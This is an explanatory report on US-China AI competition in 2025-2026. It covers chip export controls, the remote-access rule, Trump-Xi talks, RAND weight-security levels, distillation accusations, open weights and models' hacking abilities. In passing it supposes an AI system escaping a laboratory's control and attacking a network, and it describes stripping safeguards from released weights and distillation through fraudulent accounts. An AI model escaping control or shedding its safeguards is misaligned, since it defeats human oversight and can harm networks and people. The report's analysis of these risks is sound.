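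A month later, in its final days, the Biden administration tried to ration chips worldwide. Its AI Diffusion Rule put countries into three groups, a system that Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares to Allied rationing in the First World War. Close allies would have almost unrestricted access, and China and other countries under US arms embargoes would have none. Dozens of other countries, such as India, Israel and Poland, would face national caps. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS also warned then that anyone using Huawei's Ascend chips risked breaking US law, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025).

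US policy on direct chip sales to China changed repeatedly in 2025. In April, the Trump administration began requiring a license to sell the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. By August it was willing to license those sales in return for 15% of the revenue, and in December Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security set out its terms for exporting Nvidia's H200 chip to China in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January. It had previously refused export applications by default, but would now consider each one individually. An exporter had to certify that sales to China would not delay American orders, and an independent American laboratory had to test every shipment. Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.

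Nvidia had argued that selling to China would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. But none of the licensed chips had shipped by 19 September, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said there had been few Chinese orders because China was trying to build its own chips. That is plausible, but the conditions were also burdensome, and a company that could rent newer chips in Malaysia had less reason to wait for older ones at home.

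### The November 2026 rule

On 16 November 2026, BIS released a rule against such rentals, and it took effect three days later. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a "significant volume" of compute to companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Twenty-two countries are under such an embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

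| What the rule covers | What it requires | Main exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for data centres anywhere that provide significant compute to companies from restricted countries | A licence, which BIS considers case by case | Commercial recommender systems |
| Data centres that already provided such compute | A licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027 | Commercial recommender systems |
| Advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | A licence, because BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, if the exporter meets reporting requirements |

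A volume counts as significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals roughly 750 H100s. The count includes "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as sites networked to work as a unified whole.

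At DeepSeek's reported efficiency, 750 chips could repeat the final training of V3 in about 3,700 hours, or five months. A Chinese company could therefore still rent enough chips, without anyone needing a licence, to train a model that would have been near the frontier at the end of 2024, but it could hardly compete with the largest developers of late 2026. It might rent some chips at each of several unconnected sites, but splitting one training run between them would be difficult.

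The exemption for recommender systems treats narrow AI more leniently than general AI. According to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*, it covers tools that only suggest products, services or content, and excludes systems that can generate content. A Chinese video company could apparently rent thousands of chips to choose which clip a viewer sees next, but its overseas supplier would need a licence to provide the same chips for a chatbot. BIS justifies the exemption by saying that recommender systems don't pose the same threat to national security. The exemption also gives Chinese companies abroad a reason to keep some of their AI narrow.

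Under the rule, suppliers must check whether restricted companies directly or indirectly own or control a data centre's customers. The rule also applies to chips already abroad if their use changes, and to access through intermediaries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). These provisions close some gaps, but enforcement will depend on what foreign data centres know, and are willing to disclose, about who rents their chips.

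BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. It came days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. He resigned after press reports that he had had an affair with a businesswoman whom US security services suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless, and Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised the company's secrets. The government had known about overseas rentals for years, so the scandal may explain the rule's timing better than any new evidence about China's compute.

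### Did the controls slow China down?

Chinese developers have much less compute than American ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, estimated in May 2025 that about 75% of the computing power in the large AI clusters it had recorded was in the United States and about 15% in China. However, its records covered only 10% to 20% of the world total, and owners of clusters with smuggled chips have good reason not to disclose them. A cluster's location also does not reliably indicate who uses it, as Malaysia shows.

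Chinese models also reach a given level of capability later than American ones. In January 2026, Epoch calculated that they had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, and that the gap had ranged from four to fourteen months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in December 2025 that open-weight models were about four to eight months behind closed ones. The two measures overlap, because Chinese companies have released many of the best open-weight models.

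A fivefold difference in compute, like the one in Epoch's records, would produce a lag of about eight months in the calculation above. This is close to Epoch's figure of seven months, but the match may be a coincidence, because no developer trains on a whole country's chips and Chinese developers can learn from American research. American companies also had a head start and more money, so China would probably have lagged even without any controls.

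If the controls were having a growing effect, the lag would probably have widened as restrictions accumulated. By the start of 2026, it had not clearly widened. The controls may not work very well, or smuggling, rentals and chips bought before the bans may have delayed their effect.

The clearest evidence that the shortage is real comes from Chinese developers. In a 2024 interview, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek acknowledged that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it had used less compute in training. In January 2026, Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at 20% or less. He said that serving customers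 used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to next-generation research.

A chip shortage is a convenient excuse for coming second, but admitting to one is also a risk, since customers and investors don't like to hear that a company lacks chips. Lin's remark also suggests that a company short of compute may keep up in the models it sells while falling behind in the experiments that lead to new methods, which comparisons of finished models can miss.

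Critics argue that the controls, which were meant to weaken China, strengthened it by pushing it towards efficient training, its own chips and open weights. The evidence that the controls caused these three shifts varies widely from one to another.

Greater efficiency is the best-documented response to chip restrictions. DeepSeek's engineers wrote special software to cope with the H800's slow links, which they would have had less reason to do with unrestricted chips. But DeepSeek published its methods, and an American company with ten times as many chips can use them too. Efficiency therefore helps a restricted country reach a given level of AI capability sooner, but doesn't necessarily close the gap with the leader. Reaching that level sooner matters more when it brings dangerous abilities, because a small lead offers little protection once a rival can do the same damage.

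The effect on Chinese chipmaking could last longer. The controls keep Nvidia out, which gives Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought a better product. Their orders could entrench Huawei's chips, as the US Navy's orders entrenched light-water reactors. Once Chinese developers have written their software for Huawei's chips, they may not switch back even if Washington lifts every restriction. The controls on manufacturing equipment are meant to prevent this, and Bessent, who is a party to the dispute, thinks Chinese chips are still "probably many years behind". But China had wanted its own chip industry long before 2022.

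The link between chip shortages and open weights is the weakest. A company without enough chips to serve the world can still win users by publishing its model's weights and letting people run it on their own machines. This gives Chinese developers one reason to publish weights, but they also wanted to build their reputations, attract outside programmers and compete with better-known American products. Meta released the weights of its Llama models even though it had no shortage of chips.

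The controls probably delayed China's best models by some months, and they may have reduced the research behind the next ones. A few months' delay is useful if the leader spends it on safety or defence, as it could in the models of racing, but less useful if the leader spends it going faster. Whether the controls will leave the United States further ahead in ten years depends on how quickly China learns to make chips, which nobody can predict with much confidence.

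### Are both countries racing for AGI?

American politicians often describe the competition as a race. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, welcomed the November rule as a way to "protect America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). The government's AI strategy of July 2025 was titled *Winning the Race*. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI.

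American officials' words have become a poor guide to what they want to build. In a speech in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump called the United States "the world leader in superintelligence", as News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) reports. He could have meant only that America leads in AI, because an executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents, as a footnote to the November rule explains. The term normally suggests machines far more capable than people, but in this usage it also covers a program that reads X-rays.

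China's main AI policy puts more emphasis on using AI. In August 2025, its State Council, or cabinet, published the "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. The plan set targets of more than 70% adoption of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, but it did not set a date for AGI.

Chinese leaders and companies have also shown interest in AGI. In April 2023, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, called for attention to the development of general AI. Liang has described AGI as DeepSeek's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that his company was working towards artificial superintelligence. Developers in China, like those in the United States, have ambitions that go beyond their government's published targets.

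Companies in both countries seem to be trying to build AGI, while the two governments seem to be competing for a wider advantage in AI. The American government talks more about winning, and the Chinese government talks more about using AI everywhere. But China can't easily prove that it isn't racing to build AGI, because the chips that help a factory run its machines could also train a frontier model. A worried American official could see China's AI Plus policy as a cover for such a race, and a Chinese official could see American export controls as an attempt to hold back China's whole economy.

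Export controls worsen this security dilemma by increasing enmity between the United States and China, but they may also ease it by extending America's lead. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's caution equals its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. If controls increase both America's lead and the enmity by half, America is no more careful than before.

### Jeffrey Ding on invention and adoption

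If national power comes mainly from adopting a technology, AI Plus may be a better strategy than a race for AGI. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the historical case for adoption in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity raise productivity across the whole economy, but only after decades, and that the country that adopts them most widely gains the most. In many other accounts, a country rises by dominating new industries and collecting the profits while its lead lasts.

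His comparison of Germany and the United States shows the difference. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in the science-based chemical industry. The United States was less advanced in much of science, but it spread machine tools and standardised manufacturing through many industries and became the leading economy. Similarly, a century later, Japan took a large share of the markets for consumer electronics and memory chips, but the United States did better at spreading computers through the rest of its economy.

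Ding thinks the deciding factor is often the supply of ordinary engineers who can adapt a technology to a particular factory or office. A country with a few brilliant laboratories but not enough of these engineers will be slow to use its inventions. In a 2023 article, he found that China had this weakness. It ranked, on average, about 14th in the world on measures of innovation but only about 47th on measures of how well technology spread. AI Plus may therefore show that China's leaders recognise the weakness, not that they have already found a better route to power.

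By Ding's account, a seven-month lag at the frontier matters little. If a Chinese bank takes eight years to reorganise its work around AI, it makes little difference whether it starts with this year's best model or last year's. Export controls could still hurt, because the bank needs chips to run the model. The controls restrict both invention and adoption, and although they are meant to slow frontier training, they may have more effect on how many people can use AI.

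General AI could break the historical pattern in two ways. An AI system may speed up AI research, whereas an electric motor did not help its owner invent a better motor, so a short lead in AI could grow before adoption catches up. A capable enough system might also do the adapting that Ding says engineers do, which would make the main bottleneck he identifies less important. The three industrial revolutions he studied can't show whether either will happen. They are a good guide as long as AI needs skilled people to fit it into each workplace, and a weaker one if that changes.

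### Talks between Trump and Xi in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December. They discussed AI in Beijing in May but signed nothing on it. At their September meeting in Washington, they agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents to each other.

According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would continue by November. The White House did not explain what would count as an incident or what each side would have to report. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel. Even a simple channel could be useful. If an AI system escaped from a Chinese laboratory's control and attacked an American network, a quick warning might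 persuade Washington that Beijing had not ordered the attack.

Bessent described more ambitious plans on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control. Six days later, the United States announced its new chip rule, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures.

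The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not start major military actions by itself. He presented this agreement as separate from the competition over chips (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

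China's published account was compatible with the American one but more general. In it, Xi called for the two countries to work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, but he did not mention specific limits on weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the military agreement Bessent described.

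Bessent's version goes beyond the understanding between Xi and Joe Biden in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But it leaves the hardest questions open, such as whether a commander could approve a whole operation and then let software choose hundreds of targets. Kitsch Liao, of the Atlantic Council, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. They would then be involved in every decision without really making it.

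Neither government has said how it would verify the other's compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. By the standard that Patell and Guest apply to signals of restraint, a promise so easy to make is weak evidence of either government's intentions. It may be most useful as a starting point for negotiators who want to define "major military actions" and agree on records or inspections.

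Trump also rejected international rules at the Shenzhen summit, telling the other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". He accepted that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. His position allows a deal between two governments, such as the incident channel, but not a global regulator. A bilateral deal might be easier to reach than global rules, but it would give other countries little say over risks that affect them too.

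Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. As of early December, they were expected to discuss trade, AI regulation and Taiwan, according to *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), a German investors' guide. They also had a deadline, because China's suspension of its export controls on rare earths, which many electronics and weapons makers need, was due to end on 10 January 2027. China had also announced export controls on certain walking robots, their key parts and their software, starting on 29 December, and reportedly planned to restrict some AI products next.

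## How the risk of theft and copying changes what developers share

A country that can't buy enough chips to train a frontier model may still be able to get one, or much of its ability, from someone else. AI developers can lose control of their work in four ways. A thief can take a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A spy or a departing employee can pass on research ideas. A competitor with ordinary access can distil the model by training its own model on the original's answers. The developer can also publish the weights for anyone to download.

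### What each loss gives away

A model's weights are the most complete thing a thief can take, because whoever has them can run the model without paying for its training and can retrain it to drop its safeguards. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights, which would fit on a portable drive at one byte each. But the thief still needs chips to serve many users and doesn't get the people and methods that will produce the next model, so a stolen model loses value as better ones appear.

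Research ideas are harder to guard. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, they exist in code, documents, messages and people's memories, and a brief conversation can pass one on. They also stay useful for longer, because a more efficient training method may work for later models too. But the recipient needs engineers who can apply the method and enough chips to benefit from it.

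A developer that distils a rival's model gets only the skills its questions bring out, and it must already have a model to improve and the chips to train it. When a developer publishes its model's weights, everyone can lawfully get a working model, but usually not the training data or the full recipe. Publishing is the developer's own choice, but it can't be reversed because the developer can't recall the copies.

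### RAND's security levels

The usual yardstick for protecting model weights is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues wrote for RAND in 2024. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, published a short summary under the same title. According to the summary, the researchers identified 38 distinct kinds of attack and estimated which attackers could carry out each one. They then defined five security levels (SLs), each matched to a class of attacker.

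| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies on ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states on top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

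SL5 is meant to stop attackers with a hundred times the budget of those SL4 is meant to stop, so a developer that can keep out criminals may still have little protection against a determined state. Nevo and colleagues judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

*Security*, a FAR.AI talk on protecting data centres, points out that developers don't publicly state which security level they have reached. Some make narrower statements. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. It did not claim to stop sophisticated insiders or a state that specifically targeted the company. Its stated aim was therefore close to SL3 but short of it on insiders.

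Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework uses RAND's security levels as targets, recommending SL2 for models that could significantly help someone carry out a mass-casualty chemical or biological attack and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. The company added that its adoption of such measures might depend on whether other developers did the same, so commercial competition can weaken the security meant to protect a developer's lead.

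Security Level 5 (SL5) was still at the planning stage in 2026. In May, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first revision of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a detailed standard for data centres. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort covering hardware, software, staff, facilities and security operations. In the version on the website of IFP, an American think tank, the White House would coordinate the work over two to three years, with help from the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others.

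The highest level of protection would also slow everyday research. Researchers are used to trying an idea within minutes, installing outside software and working from home. Strict protection could require them to get a second person's approval to access weights and to do the most sensitive work in isolated rooms. If these rules took 30 minutes from each researcher's eight-hour day, a developer would lose about 6% of its research time, or just over three weeks a year. The actual loss could be much higher or lower. Because of this slowdown, Thiergart and colleagues want standards designed to preserve productivity.

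### The 2026 distillation accusations

Protecting a model's weights doesn't prevent distillation, because distillation doesn't require a break-in. OpenAI said in early 2025 that it was investigating whether DeepSeek had distilled its models. In a memo to a congressional committee on 12 February 2026, quoted by TechInformed, it accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers' work.

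Anthropic published more detail eleven days later in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had identified the developers through network addresses, account data and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

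The numbers in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, were much larger.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

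The totals cover periods of different lengths, so they are a poor guide to which company was busiest. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, roughly half of Alibaba's average. Anthropic also alleged that DeepSeek and Moonshot had secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, shown customers Claude's answers and saved exchanges for training.

The US government had meanwhile taken up the complaint. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes an April memo about "industrial-scale" campaigns by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said distillation was the core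 of these companies' strategy and that the Chinese government probably knew about it.

The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after DeepSeek released R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but GPT-5 still came out after the period they gave. The uncertainty about dates also affects their claim that V3's reported training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. That could be true, but most of the American models they list did not exist when V3 came out in December 2024.

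China's Commerce Ministry first responded in July, after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model. It rejected the accusation and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. In September it called the new claims groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. Chen and Li (2026) complained in the state-owned Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the agencies had given no evidence.

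That complaint is partly fair. The agencies listed companies, models and skills but did not publish the records behind their findings. Anthropic gave counts and explained how it identified the users, but outsiders can't check its account logs, and the company competes with the accused and supports chip controls. Latent Space adds that traffic alone can't easily show whether someone intends to use the answers for training, since a programmer and a distiller may both send thousands of coding questions.

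Other evidence leaves little doubt that distillation from American models is common in China. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents. In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and built 10,750 bilingual examples to train an Alibaba model. Chinese officials told American counterparts in July that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Chinese developers have also asked their regulator how to distinguish ordinary use from organised collection.

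American developers also train their models on the output of other companies' models. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had used OpenAI's output for training. Fortune (2026) reports that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to produce early training data for its Inkling model. However, learning from an open-weight model is different from using false accounts to get around a ban. The American case against Chinese companies is stronger when it concerns fraud and broken terms of use than when it treats distillation itself as theft.

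### What distillation can transfer

In the original form of distillation, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, a student model learned to match its teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gave the next word a 70% chance of being "likely" and a 20% chance of being "probable", the student learned both numbers. A competitor using a commercial service usually sees only the words the model outputs, so Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes today's practice as training on synthetic data, meaning examples another model wrote.

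Such examples can greatly improve performance. Realtid's *Kina har blivit beroende av att kopiera amerikanska AI-modeller*, a Swedish summary of reporting by The Economist, describes a July study of a small DeepSeek model. The model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it was trained on 800,000 examples from a stronger model.

Realtid also gives an estimate that Chinese models trail the best American ones by three to six months, and that the gap could be almost twice as large without distillation. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed and named engineering, algorithms, data and model design as other causes.

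Copying other developers' models is more useful for catching up with them than for overtaking them. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has reportedly warned of this, and the Shanghai researchers worried that relying on distillation could discourage original work. American companies now use more than half their compute for reinforcement learning and related methods, in which a model improves by trying out solutions, up from about 5% in early 2024. A competitor can copy some of the resulting answers but can't easily get every new ability that way.

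Blocking distillation would probably have a limited effect. Anthropic says its countermeasures have cut collection of Claude's answers by 90% to 99%, though it doesn't assume this will last. Lambert points out in *How distillation is used today* that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to act as teachers. Interconnected, a blog about technology and China, expects a complete cutoff to set some Chinese developers back temporarily and to hurt independent companies more than large ones that have their own data.

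Distillation can also spread dangerous abilities. Anthropic reports from its own research that distilling general reasoning can help a model acquire biological or cyber skills, even when the copied exchanges contain little on those subjects. Claude's safeguards do not transfer with these skills. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, but it is plausible because reasoning helps with many tasks, and developers have to train a model separately to refuse dangerous questions.

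### Why a lead has to be secure to be useful

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader can be more careful when it is further ahead. The threat of theft turns this into an argument for security:

1. Caution takes time, for example to test a model or delay its release.
2. A developer can afford that time only if it is ahead of less careful rivals.
3. A rival that steals the developer's best model removes its lead.
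4. A developer that can't prevent theft therefore can't rely on its lead to pay for caution.

The first premise is mostly right, though a developer can do some safety work while it trains the next model. The second does not hold if rivals agree to slow down together or a law binds them all. In that case, security matters mainly because it keeps the model away from people the agreement or law doesn't cover.

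The third premise is too strong as it stands, because weights are only part of a lead. A thief that lacks chips or skilled researchers may soon fall behind again. The following rough formula takes this into account:

usable lead = (L − c) × (1 − pf)

L is the lead in months, c is the delay that security causes, p is the probability of theft, and f is the share of the lead that a theft removes. In a hypothetical case, a developer is 8 months ahead and has a 50% chance of having its weights stolen. Strong security would delay it by 2 months and cut that chance to 10%.

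| Security | Usable lead if theft removes all of it | Usable lead if theft removes half |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 4 months | 6 months |
| Strong | 5.4 months | 5.7 months |

Strong security is worthwhile if a theft would wipe out the whole lead, but not quite worthwhile if half the lead would survive. The share of the lead that a theft would wipe out, f, could rise as AI does more of the research, because a thief with enough chips could then use the stolen model to develop its successor as well as using it as a product. The case for strong security is therefore stronger for systems close to general AI than for the models of 2024.

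A developer with a secure lead may still use it to go faster, and secrecy can frighten rivals. A state that can't steal a model might sabotage the project instead, and Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make mutual restraint harder. A developer that wants to use its lead for caution should therefore guard its weights closely but let others verify what its models can do. Publishing test results reveals much less than publishing the methods that produced them.

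### How secrecy changes the work

Developers already publish less than they used to. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and methods, citing competition and safety. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding back some strategic papers for six months. Fear of theft is only one motive, since companies also have commercial reasons to keep discoveries from competitors.

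Publishing less probably slows the field, because developers have to rediscover what others already know. It can also widen the gap between the leaders and everyone else. Epoch AI argues that developers with little compute are unlikely to find new methods faster than those with a lot, and that one way they can keep up is by copying the leaders' innovations. Secrecy makes copying harder for universities as well as foreign rivals.

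Users get less information too. Claude now shows only a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful for training a competitor but makes it harder for customers to check how Claude reached an answer. The American agencies go further and advise companies to subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) says providers could limit the depth of reasoning or switch suspects to a weaker model without telling them. An academic who runs the same safety test thousands of times might be mistaken for a distiller, receive altered answers and so publish false results about the model.

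Companies also have more reason to work with their own government's security agencies. In the April memo, the White House promised to share information about foreign distillation with AI companies and help them coordinate, according to ASIS International. Agencies know things about foreign spies that a company can't discover alone, and SL5 may be impossible without the agencies' help. The drawback is that testing can become more confined to a company's home country. Chen and Li cite a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to let Britain's AI Security Institute test its latest model before release.

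Developers will probably vet staff more strictly, since computer security can't stop a trusted employee from leaving with ideas they remember. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. But vetting that treats nationality as a risk could backfire. Epoch AI notes that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions tend to stay. If suspicion drove them back to China, they would lawfully take their knowledge with them.

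High security also favours large projects, because much of its cost doesn't depend on a project's size. If protection costs $2 billion a year, it adds 40% to a $5 billion annual budget but only 4% to a $50 billion one. A government might conclude that one well-guarded national project was safer than five weaker ones. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, fewer teams usually means less corner-cutting. But a single project would also concentrate power and leave nobody outside it with the skill to notice its mistakes.

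### The case for openness

Open weights let researchers examine a model's internals, repeat an experiment on exactly the same version and publish an unwelcome result without the developer's permission. With a closed model, the developer can change the system or withdraw access during a study. Open-source software benefits from similar scrutiny, but the comparison is limited because when someone finds a flaw in open weights, the developer can release a corrected model but can't repair the copies already in use.

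Openness also increases competition. In July 2026, Fortune compared prices per million output tokens, the pieces of words a model produces. An organisation that needed a billion tokens a month would pay:

| Model | Monthly cost |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable | $50,000 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | $15,000 |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | $4,400 |
| DeepSeek V4 | $870 |

The models differ in quality, so the cheapest isn't always the best value. Still, Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that several American companies find Chinese open models useful enough to build products on. Chen and Li report that nearly 200 American start-ups have urged their government not to cut off access.

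Countries without a frontier developer may gain the most from open models. A university in a poorer country could adapt one to a local language that no large company finds profitable to support, and a hospital could run one without sending patients' records abroad. A foreign government or company can't later switch off the hospital's copy. Free weights remove one large cost, but these users still need chips, electricity and engineers, so access remains unequal.

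The main objection is that criminals and hostile states can also download a model's published weights and remove its safeguards. In a 2024 paper, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argue for judging open models by their marginal risk, the harm they add to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. By that standard, the case for openness is strong for a model that translates textbooks or summarises medical notes, but much weaker for the first model that can teach a novice to make a dangerous virus, because its release could not be undone. A developer can reduce the risk by waiting to publish the weights until others have tested the model and defenders have had time to prepare, but the delay helps only if nobody steals the weights first.

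## How cyber capabilities and security incidents delay or restrict models

Developers guard a model's weights partly because of what others could do with the model. In 2026, models became good enough at breaking into computer networks that it affected their release. Companies limited who could use the most dangerous functions, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access, and OpenAI twice paused training.

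### Why coding skill brings hacking skill

Programmers looking for bugs to fix and hackers looking for bugs to exploit do much the same work. Both read the code, guess where it might fail, run a test and revise the guess. A developer that trains a model to write and repair software therefore also teaches it many of a hacker's skills, intentionally or not.

The test results fit this explanation. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), an August warning about its unreleased model Astra, reported major advances in coding and cybersecurity together. According to UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did about as well as its rivals on isolated hacking tasks but stood out on long sequences of actions. The ability to follow a long plan is useful in almost any job, so a developer can't easily improve it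 for office work without also improving it for hacking.

Smaller models can also be skilled at hacking. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, a lighter model for everyday work, broke through browser software in 50.5% of attempts in a company test, compared with 53.5% for the larger GPT-6.2 Astra. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave both models its highest cyber risk rating.

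General models develop abilities that their developers did not set out to build and have to test for afterwards. Narrow systems mostly avoid this problem. AlphaFold can't break into a network, however good it becomes at predicting proteins. It could help someone design a harmful protein, but that danger lies within its field, and its developers can anticipate it.

### The balance between attack and defence

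Whether such skill makes the world less safe depends on the balance between attack and defence. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, assess this balance by how easy offensive and defensive uses of AI are to develop and deploy, how well they work and how they affect society. They think attackers often have the advantage, because exploiting an existing weakness takes less coordination than protecting a whole system.

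Suppose that a company's network has 20 flaws, and that an attacker has a 5% chance of finding and using each one before the company repairs it. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one attack works is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If AI helps the attacker and doubles the chance for each flaw to 10%, the total rises to 88%. If AI helps the company and halves the chance to 2.5%, the total falls to 40%. Real attackers often need to exploit several flaws in a row, which favours the defender. The example still shows why a company can repair most of its flaws in time and be at serious risk.

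The same model can give the advantage to attackers or defenders. Corsi and colleagues consider a model's raw ability, who can use it, how easily people can modify it, how its developer releases it and what safeguards it has. In cybersecurity, it also matters a great deal whether defenders get a new model before attackers do, and whether they can repair flaws as quickly as AI finds them.

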